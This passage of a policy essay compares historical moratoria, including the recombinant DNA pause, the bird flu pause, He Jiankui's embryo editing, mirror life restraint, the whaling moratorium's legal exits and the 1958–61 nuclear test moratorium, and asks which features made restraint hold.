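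The breach harmed no one, and the researchers eventually followed the rule. It is more worrying that people who knew of the violation, including a senior official at the funding agency, did not make it public. Scientists who know one another well can see much of each other's work, but they may also prefer to settle an embarrassing matter quietly.

The NIH treated a later violator more severely. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and had to resign as head of a division. Cline had evaded his university's committee by going abroad, but he still needed American money for his other research, so the NIH could impose a penalty that Israel and Italy had not.

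Scientists could also avoid domestic rules lawfully by working abroad. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reports that the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to England for work on human insulin that American rules did not then allow. The Asilomar organisers had hoped that countries would match precautions to risks consistently, but where they did not, a determined team could look for the most permissive country.

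The funding rules did not cover private companies, which many people at the time saw as a serious loophole. David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed the rules anyway. Berg believed that companies complied better than almost any university. They could afford secure laboratories, and they feared that their neighbours would picket them or force them to close. This fear was reasonable, because in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the ban to six.

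This explanation is plausible, although it rests on the recollections of two men who were proud of the guidelines, and no agency routinely checked what firms did. Complying cost a company little compared with the value of a new drug, and a local ban could have stopped its work entirely. An outside penalty like this depends on a company having neighbours who can see it as a danger and a city government willing to act.

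### The criticisms of Asilomar

The organisers kept the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of gene splicing in weapons off the agenda, as Baltimore announced at the opening session. Berg later explained that the scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare and little to say about it. One working group still added a statement that military use was perhaps the greatest danger and that a treaty should ban it. The Biological Weapons Convention already covered such weapons, though the Soviet Union was ignoring it.

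Berg and Baltimore defend the narrow agenda by arguing that it made agreement possible. They think similar meetings would fail on subjects such as stem cell research, where people disagree about religion and morality more than about evidence. This is a good defence of what they did in 1975. But it also makes Asilomar less useful as a model for a ban on value lock-in, because such a ban would have to deal with the disputes over values that the organisers left out.

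Another complaint is that scientists were judges in their own case. Most participants worked in fields that stood to benefit from the research, and few came from public health or environmental science. Berg was struck by how readily they saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique. Other critics thought the meeting was too cautious. Cohen and Boyer remembered it as a kind of witch hunt in which scientists were afraid to say the risks were small. If both complaints are partly right, the vote reflected social pressure as well as opinion, which may help explain why people then complied.

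Some critics object to scientists governing themselves. An essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that the meeting's real legacy is this approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule. According to the essay, self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a time, but it has ultimately bred distrust. Berg had answered a similar charge years earlier. He thought scientists gained the public's trust because the people with the most to lose from a delay had drawn attention to the danger themselves. The presence of so many journalists also made it hard to portray the meeting as secret.

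The events of the following years partly support each side. Congress never passed a law to control the research, so the public apparently accepted the arrangement. But Cambridge imposed its own ban, an activist group sued the NIH over the guidelines, and some of the scientists involved were so bruised that they swore never to take part in anything similar. Anyone who volunteers information about a danger and is mostly blamed for it may be less candid next time.

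The hazard also proved far smaller than many had feared. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Watson came to think the whole effort was a mistake. Berg accepts that he and his colleagues overestimated the risk, but he thinks caution was sensible when they had no data. I find his reply convincing for a seven-month pause, because a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a short delay even if the epidemic never comes.

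The good outcome, however, left the precautions largely untested. Grace reports that the weakened bacteria, which were supposed to die outside the laboratory, were hardier than their makers believed. No one knows what scientists would have done if the evidence in 1975 had looked worse. They gave up a few experiments for longer, but abandoning most of the field would have been a much greater sacrifice, and their agreement might not have survived it.

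### The bird flu pause of 2012

Flu researchers also paused their own work a generation later. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of the teams' papers. In January 2012, thirty-nine leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this research for sixty days.

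The pause lasted a year, and no breach came to light. It had the features that helped in 1974: the field was small, most of its leaders signed, and they expected to resume. But both teams already had their main results, so they gave up less than scientists who stop before making a discovery. The advisory board also changed its mind in March 2012, and both journals published the research while the pause was still in force. Journals can deny scientists credit for dangerous work, but the work has already been done by the time they receive the paper.

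The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, although those with American funding had to wait for new US rules. In October 2014 the US government suspended funding for certain experiments that might make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in December 2017, after creating a review process. The government could maintain this second halt against the scientists' wishes, but the halt applied only to research that the United States paid for.

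### Heritable genome editing and He Jiankui

In 2015 scientists faced the prospect of editing human embryos so that the resulting children would pass the changes on to their descendants. Berg and Baltimore were among those who publicly discouraged any attempt to create such a child. That December, an international summit that Baltimore chaired declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were settled and society reached a broad consensus. The summit did not say who would decide when these conditions were met.

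In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited such work but carried no serious penalty. Official investigators said He had raised the money himself and evaded oversight, so the usual funders had little power over him.

Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and some had urged him not to go ahead, but none of them alerted the public. As at UCSF, what colleagues knew privately gave the violator no reason to stop. He then publicised the births himself. In 1974 the need to publish had discouraged cheating because biologists expected their colleagues to condemn it. He seems to have expected acclaim, so publicity was part of the attraction. Unlike the biologists of 1974, he apparently judged L to be small.

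He was badly mistaken. Scientists around the world denounced him, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. These penalties may deter others, but they could not undo what he did to the children. Someone who misjudges the response can therefore defeat a restraint even when the response is severe, and if the act is irreversible, one misjudgement may be enough.

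### The effort to forgo mirror life

The current attempt to prevent mirror life is closer to a ban on lock-in, because its supporters want to stop anyone from creating it even once. Many of life's molecules have a "handedness", like a left or right glove. Mirror life, which does not yet exist, would be an organism built entirely from molecules with the opposite handedness. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years.

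Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from infecting people, animals and plants. In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned of this danger in *Science* and published a supporting 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after analysing the risks. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant to research mirror cells.

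Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026) says that the moratorium on mirror bacteria has held so far, and credits five conditions. Scientists in the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work, the community was small, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its position on being first. These conditions fit the 1974 pause fairly well, but the article uses them to explain a success that is less than two years old. Adamala's decision to give up a funded project is better evidence of restraint than the fact that nobody has made a mirror bacterium, because nobody can make one yet.

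Specialists widely agree on this. John Glass, a synthetic biologist whom Ireland (2026) quotes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, says that "pretty much everyone agrees". The size of the danger is still somewhat uncertain, and no one can settle it by building a mirror bacterium. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") reports that British scientific advisers see arguments in both directions, since reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

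The harder problem is deciding which research to forgo. Individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and most scientists want to keep developing them, but some of the same advances would bring a complete mirror cell closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to identify which research to restrict and which only to monitor. The 1974 committee could name two kinds of experiment that laboratories were about to do. With mirror life, the forbidden act is creating a complete cell, which would come after a long series of useful steps that each laboratory can truthfully call harmless on their own.

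Funders and suppliers could still make the last steps toward mirror organisms difficult. Proposals in 2026 include refusing grants for work aimed at creating them and screening orders for unusual genetic material. But Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments have not yet set out any policy on mirror life. The scientists have continued to meet, most recently in Singapore in September 2026, and their restraint remains voluntary.

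RAND researchers doubt that this will be enough. In a July 2026 strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they warn that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the evidence of danger or believe they can control it. A government might also think it could use mirror bacteria as a weapon. The researchers recommend that the United States work openly with China from the start, because an effort confined to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also argue for combining shared norms with monitoring and deterrence before the first organism exists, since containment might become impossible once an experiment succeeds.

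## The whaling moratorium: a ban with legal exits and outside penalties

The whaling moratorium was the only one of the four restraints that forbade an established business. When the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero, companies in several countries were earning money from whales, and their governments wanted them to continue. Members had several lawful ways out of the ban, and Japan, Norway and Iceland used all of them. *IWC70 Hobart 2026* (D., 2026) reports that whalers have killed more than 45,000 whales since 1986, or roughly 1,100 a year. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) puts the annual catch in the 1960s at nearly 70,000. American threats against the whaling states' fishing industries caused part of that decline, which makes whaling the clearest of the four cases for studying an outside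 penalty.

### Soviet fleets and false catch reports

The commission's earlier rules had failed partly because each government policed its own fleet. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), which created the commission, requires each government to prosecute its own whalers and report the violations its own inspectors find. The Soviet Union used this arrangement to hide illegal whaling on a huge scale.

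In *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), the biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham used surviving Soviet records to estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left about 179,000 of them unreported. In the Southern Hemisphere, the fleets took more than 48,000 humpbacks and reported 2,710. State planners set production targets and paid crews extra for exceeding them, although the convention forbids bonuses for whales killed illegally. The inspectors on the factory ships answered to the government that had set the targets.

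Other countries noticed the results but could not prove the cause. Humpback numbers collapsed off Australia and New Zealand in the early 1960s, and the whaling stations there closed. The full explanation came only in the 1990s, when Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, disclosed the falsified reports. Insiders supplied the decisive evidence decades after the fact, as they did with the secret Soviet weapons programme.

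Members had discussed putting foreign observers on whaling ships since the 1950s, but the scheme started only in 1972, when Japan and the Soviet Union began carrying each other's observers in the Antarctic. Large-scale killing of protected species mostly stopped, though some misreporting continued, and an observer from one whaling nation had reasons to be lenient with another. A crew needs hours on an open deck to cut up a large whale, so one honest observer could raise the chance of detection from almost nothing to near certainty. For that reason, observers worked better on whaling ships than they could in a biological laboratory.

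### How a member can refuse a rule

The convention's detailed rules are in a schedule that lists protected species, seasons and catch limits. Each member has one vote, and changing the schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast for and against. A member can object to a change within ninety days. The others then get extra time to object, and the change binds only members that have not objected. Members used this right early. Australia, for example, objected to a rule on sperm whales in 1951, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*.

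Article VIII provides a second way out. Whatever the rest of the convention says, a government may permit its nationals to kill as many whales for scientific research as it thinks fit. It must report the permits but does not need approval for them. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so a research programme can lawfully supply meat to shops. Finally, a member can leave the convention on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January.

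A state that lets the objection period pass, or that objects and later withdraws its objection, cannot object to the same rule again. It must then obey, issue research permits or leave.

### The 1982 vote

By the early 1980s most members of the commission did not hunt whales. Membership had grown from about fifteen countries in the early 1970s to nearly forty, as campaigners persuaded governments without whaling industries to join. In July 1982 the commission adopted the moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions; 24 votes were needed. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union, Iceland, Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against.

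The new paragraph set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season in the Antarctic and from 1986 for coastal whaling, which gave the industry three years to wind down. It left the ban open to change. The whaling commission was to keep the limits "under review, based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest it was to assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". The California Coastal Commission (2010) quotes the full text.

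Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule*, from its thirty-fourth meeting, records that the ban became binding on everyone else on 3 February 1983. Iceland's parliament decided by one vote not to object, partly because it feared for fish exports to the United States. Peru withdrew its objection within months. In 1985 the Soviet government insisted that the schedule should say that the zero limits did not bind it, Japan or Norway. The ban therefore at first exempted the countries that caught most of the whales.

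### American pressure on Japan

The convention does not punish a member for objecting, but American law did. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 lets the president restrict fish imports from a country whose fishing or whaling undermines an international conservation agreement. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 went further by requiring the government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half once the commerce secretary certified that the country had undermined the whaling commission.

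Japan had a large fleet fishing off Alaska, and the catch was worth far more than its whales. In November 1984 it agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed in return not to certify it. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the secretary to certify Japan. The Supreme Court upheld the bargain by five votes to four in June 1986. Japan then withdrew its objection in stages: for the Antarctic fleet from May 1987, for minke and Bryde's whales near its coast from that October, and for sperm whales from April 1988.

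In the inequality used for the earlier cases, the United States had raised L, the loss from a breach, above anything the commission could have imposed. Japan whaled openly, so detection was not an obstacle. Norway killed 752 minke whales under its objection in 1986 and 1987, then stopped commercial whaling when it too faced possible American sanctions, in its case on seafood, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by five campaign groups.

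The pressure soon became much weaker because American boats were taking over the fishing grounds off Alaska and the government was cutting every foreign quota to make room for them. By 1988 Japan had almost no quota left to lose. The United States certified Japan that year for its research whaling and denied it further fishing rights. The Los Angeles Times' *Grim Report on Whales* noted in June 1989 that the sanctions were still in place, but Japan continued its research whaling.

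The other penalty, a ban on imports, was harder to use because it would have raised prices for American consumers and invited a challenge under world trade rules. Norway was also a NATO ally. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the Commerce Department certified it, but President Bill Clinton imposed no trade sanctions, and no president has ever restricted imports over whaling. Whaling states could reasonably conclude that the American threat had depended mostly on fishing quotas and had ended when the quotas did.

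### Norway's objection and Iceland's reservation

Norway had stopped commercial whaling without withdrawing its objection, so it could start again without breaking any rule. It also ran a small hunt under research permits from 1988 to 1994. The International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 2000* (2000) describes Norway as exercising its "right to set national catch limits" under the objection. Between 1988 and 2001 the commission passed a series of non-binding resolutions asking Norway to stop. Russia has also kept the Soviet objection but has not resumed commercial whaling.

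Iceland had no objection to rely on, so it hunted under research permits from 1986 to 1989, killing about 90 whales a year and exporting most of the meat to Japan. The commission's resolutions had some influence. In 1989 Iceland cut its planned catch from 90 to 68 after the commission asked it to reconsider, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*. The American delegate still said after the same meeting that "there really has not been a moratorium on whaling".

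Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. It promised not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while members were making progress on a new management system. The commission had refused these terms twice before accepting them by a single vote in October 2002. Many members said that a state should not be able to leave a treaty and return without the one rule it disliked. The reservation in effect restored the right to object that Iceland had given up in 1983, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

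### Japan's research permits and the 2014 judgment

Japan turned to research permits as soon as it gave up its objection. Its largest whaling companies had pooled their assets in a new firm, Kyodo Senpaku, which sent a factory ship to the Antarctic in the 1987–88 season to collect minke whales for science. Other members condemned the programme almost at once. The commission eventually passed at least 25 resolutions against Japanese research whaling, by the Environmental Investigation Agency's count, but Article VIII left the decision on permits to Japan.

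Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, with New Zealand intervening in support. The case concerned the second Antarctic programme, which began in 2005 and set annual targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated scientific aims. They did not try to decide whether Japan's real motive was commercial.

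In March 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan was not killing whales "for purposes of" scientific research, though it accepted that some of the work was science. Japan had given little thought to methods that did not kill whales and could not properly explain its sample sizes. It had also caught far fewer whales than planned, and no humpbacks, without changing its research aims, which suggested that it had never needed the larger numbers. Article VIII therefore did not protect the permits, and the court ordered Japan to revoke them.

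Japan obeyed the judgment, and its fleet killed no whales in the Antarctic the following summer. In October 2015 it responded to the ruling by telling the UN that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources in the sea. It then started a new Antarctic programme with a smaller quota, which killed 1,337 minke whales over four seasons. The judgment closed the old programme and reduced the catch, but after Japan's withdrawal from the court's jurisdiction nobody could bring the same case again.

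### Japan's withdrawal

At the commission's 2018 meeting in Brazil, Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and a lower voting threshold for changing the rules. Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada* ("Proposal that made room for whale hunting is blocked") reports that a majority voted the proposal down. On 26 December Japan announced its withdrawal, six days before the annual deadline for giving notice. It left on 30 June 2019, and its whalers began a commercial hunt the next day.

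Japan then ended its Antarctic hunt and confined its whalers to its own waters, which surprised many people who had expected unrestricted whaling. The law of the sea still obliges Japan to work with international bodies on conserving whales, and without Article VIII a hunt on the high seas would have been harder to defend. Antarctic voyages were also expensive. The Environmental Investigation Agency's figures imply that Japan killed more than 500 whales a year in its last research seasons and about 290 a year from 2020 to 2023.

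The commission had failed to negotiate an end to Japan's Antarctic whaling. In 2010 members discussed a compromise that would have allowed limited commercial catches under international control, and Japan said the main obstacle was the demand that it give up Antarctic whaling. It did give it up in 2019, but by then it had left the commission and had no binding limit on its catches in home waters.

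### Whether exits save a regime or hollow it out

Legal scholars and political scientists disagree about how exit options affect a treaty. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer argues that a right to leave can encourage states to join and to accept more demanding terms, because they can withdraw if circumstances change. The same right lets them leave when the obligations become burdensome. A member that can credibly threaten to leave may also gain more influence over the rules.

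In their 2001 article *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner study escape clauses, which let governments suspend a trade commitment under domestic pressure. They conclude that such a clause works best if using it carries a penalty, but not one so severe that no government ever uses it. Governments will use the clause all the time if there is no penalty, but if the penalty is too severe, a government under heavy pressure will break the agreement or refuse to sign it.

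The convention sets no penalty for objecting to a whaling rule, so by this reasoning objecting was far too easy. American law supplied a penalty for a few years, and Japan and Norway stopped using their objections while it lasted. But the penalty applied mainly to objections, and penalising one exit does less when easier ones remain open. Japan moved to research permits, which the United States found harder to penalise, and when the court made permits harder to defend, Japan withdrew from the convention.

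The exits probably helped the ban pass. If states had been unable to object, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union might all have left in 1982, or fewer states might have voted for a rule that would drive those three out. A rival organisation was possible, since Iceland, Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded one for the North Atlantic in 1992. Japan stayed in the International Whaling Commission for 33 years after the ban took effect, though a critic might say that it merely kept whaling as a member.

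 Even so, membership obliged it to report its catches and gave Australia grounds to take it to court.

The ban also stopped some countries that had wanted to continue. Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against it, yet all three ended commercial whaling around the time it took effect. Their industries were small, so they had less to lose than Japan. As Downs and colleagues would predict, members complied when the rule required little change and found a way out when it required a lot.

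### Catches before and after the ban

Tables in the Environmental Investigation Agency's briefing let readers sort the whales killed since the ban took effect by the exit their hunters used. The figures run to the end of 2023.

| Exit | State | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Norway | 17,337 (including a few hundred under permits) |
| Objection | Japan, to 1988 | 5,519 |
| Research permits | Japan, 1987–2019 | 17,637 |
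| Research permits | Iceland | about 560 |
| Reservation | Iceland, from 2006 | 1,478 |
| Withdrawal | Japan, from July 2019 | 1,430 |

Objections account for about half of the total and permits for about two-fifths. The table leaves out the whales that Soviet fleets killed under their own objection before stopping in 1987. Nearly all of this killing was lawful, apart from the Antarctic programme that the court condemned and the whaling under Iceland's disputed reservation. Someone who counted only violations would therefore find a very good record of compliance.

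Most of the fall in catches came before the moratorium. Whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s, far fewer than at the peak in the 1960s. By then they had nearly exhausted the larger species, vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, and the commission had protected the most depleted species one by one. In 1979 it also banned factory ships from hunting anything except minke whales. The moratorium can explain at most the later drop from over 10,000 a year to about 1,100.

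Japan's Antarctic catches are the best evidence that the moratorium deserves some of that credit. Japan killed 1,941 minke whales there in each of the last two seasons under its objection to the ban, then averaged about 306 a season over the next eight under research permits. Demand for whale meat could hardly have fallen by five-sixths in one year, so the ban and the American threat together must explain most of the drop.

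Norway's record suggests that demand has since become more important. It killed about 2,000 minke whales a year in the decade before the commission adopted the ban. It has been free to set its own quotas since 1993, but in 2023 its whalers took only 507 of the 1,000 whales allowed, despite government subsidies. In a 2022 poll, two per cent of Norwegians said they often ate whale meat. Japan had more than 4,300 tonnes of unsold whale meat in freezers before its 2024 season. If the moratorium ended, catches might not rise much, although that is partly because the ban kept the industry small for forty years and customers lost the habit of eating whale meat.

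Some whale populations have recovered strongly. Alex Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had grown from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, close to their number before whaling. In September 2026 some 50,000 humpbacks were on their yearly migration to Antarctic feeding grounds, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) moved the fin whale from "endangered" to "vulnerable" in 2018. Antarctic blue whales, however, are still at a few per cent of their original numbers.

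The commission had already protected humpbacks and blue whales in the 1960s, so the moratorium deserves less credit for these recoveries than campaigners often give it. For humpbacks, the end of illegal Soviet whaling probably did more than the 1982 vote. The moratorium mainly spared minke whales, which were the industry's chief remaining target and were not badly depleted. It may have helped the larger species later by ensuring that no commercial fleet was ready to hunt them when their numbers grew.

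### The whaling states' case for a review

Whaling governments argue that the other members broke the 1982 bargain. The convention requires changes to the schedule to rest "on scientific findings" and take account of the whaling industry's interests. The commission's scientific committee had not recommended a ban covering all stocks, and the moratorium provided for a review by 1990.

The commission's scientific committee developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates cautious catch limits from estimates of whale numbers and past catches. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. Members accepted the formula a year later but refused to use it until they had agreed on a system of inspection and observation. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006 and 2007. Over the same period, the commission kept rejecting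 a Japanese request for an interim catch of 50 minke whales for four coastal communities.

Opponents of whaling reply that they promised only to consider a change. They also had good reason to insist on inspection first, because the Soviet Union had corrupted the catch data. Campaign groups add that the governments seeking to revive whaling will not pay for the monitoring it would require. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) says that the three whaling states now calculate their own limits, which the IWC has not endorsed, and that its procedure is more cautious than theirs.

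The whaling states have the stronger argument about procedure. Some members, such as Australia and Britain, came to oppose commercial whaling in principle, and no estimate of whale numbers would have changed their votes. They were entitled to that view, but the commission had adopted the ban on different grounds. Setting the limits at zero took three-quarters of the votes, and raising them would take the same, so a determined quarter of the members can keep a temporary measure in place indefinitely. Hanson feared that a small group could prolong the long reflection in a similar way.

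### The moratorium in 2026

In September 2024 the commission voted 37 to 12, with eight abstentions, for a resolution declaring the moratorium still necessary and urging whaling states, whether members or not, to submit their catch calculations for scientific review. It was the commission's first resolution on commercial whaling in more than twenty years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Norway voted against it and Iceland abstained. Japan, which had no vote, had added fin whales to its hunt that summer without first telling the commission's scientists.

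Japan's quotas for 2024 totaled about 440 whales, including about 60 fin whales, and Kyodo Senpaku launched a new factory ship that cost about $47 million. Norway's quota that year was 1,157 minke whales. Iceland's quotas for 2026 were 150 fin and 168 minke whales (Williams, 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*), and its whalers had caught 80 fin whales by 9 September.

The commission held its seventieth meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, supported by Palau, Togo and two other Caribbean states, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the proposal, withdrew it on the last day, as Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic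 also failed, four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* ("Bitter result in Hobart"), conservation groups believe that Japan has organised an alliance of African and Caribbean states to represent its interests since it left the commission. If they are right, Japan still has some influence over the commission's rules, although it is no longer bound by them.

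Iceland may be the next country to stop whaling. Its government, which has a majority in parliament, said in September that it would introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Hvalur, the country's last active whaling company, expects to survive, and its head told Reuters that earlier bills had not become law, the Greek outlet Dnews reports. In a June poll, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and about a third supported it. If the bill passes, Icelandic police and courts will be able to enforce the ban against Hvalur, a power the commission has never had over any whaler.

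## Which features went with success across the cases

In the four regimes, actors mostly kept the rule when they had little to gain from breaking it, or when others could see a breach and someone with power over the violator was willing to respond. The Soviet weapons programme and much of the whaling after 1986 went ahead where neither condition was met. Four cases are too few to prove the pattern, but three more provide a rough check.

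### The four regimes side by side

The last three rows of the table take the three senses of "held" one at a time.

| | Outer Space Treaty (territorial claims) | Biological Weapons Convention | Recombinant DNA pause | Whaling moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation when agreed | Very low | Low for the US and Britain, high for the Soviet Union | Moderate | High for a few states, none for most |
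| Temptation later | Rising at the lunar south pole | Uncertain, since new methods can raise it | Higher after the pause, in the race for insulin | Falling as demand shrank |
| Visibility of a breach | High for a formal claim; gradual occupation is visible but disputable | Very low | High for anyone who published | High |
| Who could punish | Other states, acting alone | Other states; the Security Council, subject to veto | Funders and colleagues | The US, through fishing quotas and trade |
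| Exits | Withdrawal after a year | Withdrawal after three months | None needed, since the pause was only a request | Objection, reservation, research permits, withdrawal |
| Duration | Since 1967 | Since 1975 | Seven months | Since the 1985–86 season |
| Capable actors | Two close to landing in 1967, about five now | Many states | A few laboratories | Several states, three of them large whalers |
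| Did members comply? | Yes | The Soviet Union did not; others are hard to check | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Mostly, because the exits were lawful |
| Did it change behaviour? | Probably little | Little among the major powers | Yes, for a few experiments | Yes, substantially |
| Did it last? | Yes | Yes, on paper | It ended as planned, and rules replaced it | Yes, though Japan left |

No regime required a large sacrifice, achieved full compliance and also lasted a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has the cleanest record but probably had the least effect. The whaling moratorium has a poor reputation, but it shrank an industry that several governments wanted to keep.

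Actors could lawfully leave or decline all four regimes, so the option to exit does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The number of capable actors does not distinguish them either. The biological convention had many capable actors, but its most damaging breach came from a superpower that had helped to write it.

### Five explanations, none of which covers every case

One explanation is that actors keep rules when the forbidden act would bring them little. That accounts for the Moon, for the American and British renunciation of biological weapons, and for Brazil, Peru and South Korea, which gave up small whaling industries. It does not explain Japan well, which cut its Antarctic catch sharply while its whalers still had ships and customers, or Berg and Mertz, who gave up experiments they badly wanted to do. Self-interest could be defined to include avoiding a penalty, but it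 would then fit any outcome.

Visibility explains why biologists who needed to publish kept the 1974 pause, while Soviet weapons scientists, who had no need to publish, were free to use the same techniques. But it doesn't explain what happened with whaling, since Japan, Norway and Iceland continued killing whales for decades even though everybody knew.

Moral revulsion helps explain why governments hide biological weapons rather than display them, and why so many countries without whalers voted against whaling. It did not stop the Soviet leadership from developing biological weapons, and it does not explain restraint on the Moon, since few people find territorial claims disgusting. In these cases, revulsion mostly influenced people who did not want the forbidden thing anyway. It affected those who did want it when campaigners turned it into a penalty, as they did through American fishing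 law.

The best evidence that outside penalties mattered is the timing of Japan's retreat, which followed the threat to its fishing off Alaska. Penalties also explain part of the DNA pause, because biologists depended on the NIH for money. They explain poorly why the United States claimed no territory during the Moon landings of 1969 to 1972, because no state had threatened it with any particular punishment for making a claim.

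Most members of the Outer Space Treaty show restraint on the Moon because they cannot reach it. Inability does not explain the DNA pause, because the method worked and laboratories were already asking for materials, or the whaling ban, because fleets were already hunting whales.

Low gain and outside penalties together best explain the outcomes, though the penalties need visibility to work. But with five explanations and only four cases, some combination can always be found that fits. A fairer test is whether this combination would have predicted which other restraints held and which collapsed.

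### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that all three countries hurried to carry out more tests before talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

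The combination predicts that the testing moratorium would fail. Military leaders on both sides wanted new weapons, and the main penalty for testing was that the other side would test too. The moratorium nevertheless lasted nearly three years. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. It carried out 31 in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, reports that a Soviet negotiator later said the Soviet Union resumed because it could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons development.

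The prediction was right about the outcome but explains little of how it came about. The negotiators had spent most of their time on inspection. Experts had proposed about 170 monitoring posts, which they thought would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet side long insisted on what amounted to a veto over such visits. American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret, but it resumed testing openly, with explosions nobody could miss. Visibility did not deter the Soviet leaders because they were willing to accept the response.

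Moving first also gave the Soviet Union a lead. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. If one side can prepare quietly during a moratorium while the other waits, the side that plans to end it has an advantage. The experience made a second attempt harder. Kennedy (1963) said that January, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, that his government had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium on testing".

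That summer the three powers settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not require inspectors, and it left underground testing legal, which is partly why the American military chiefs accepted it. As Burr and Montford point out, the treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers but helped make underground tests routine.

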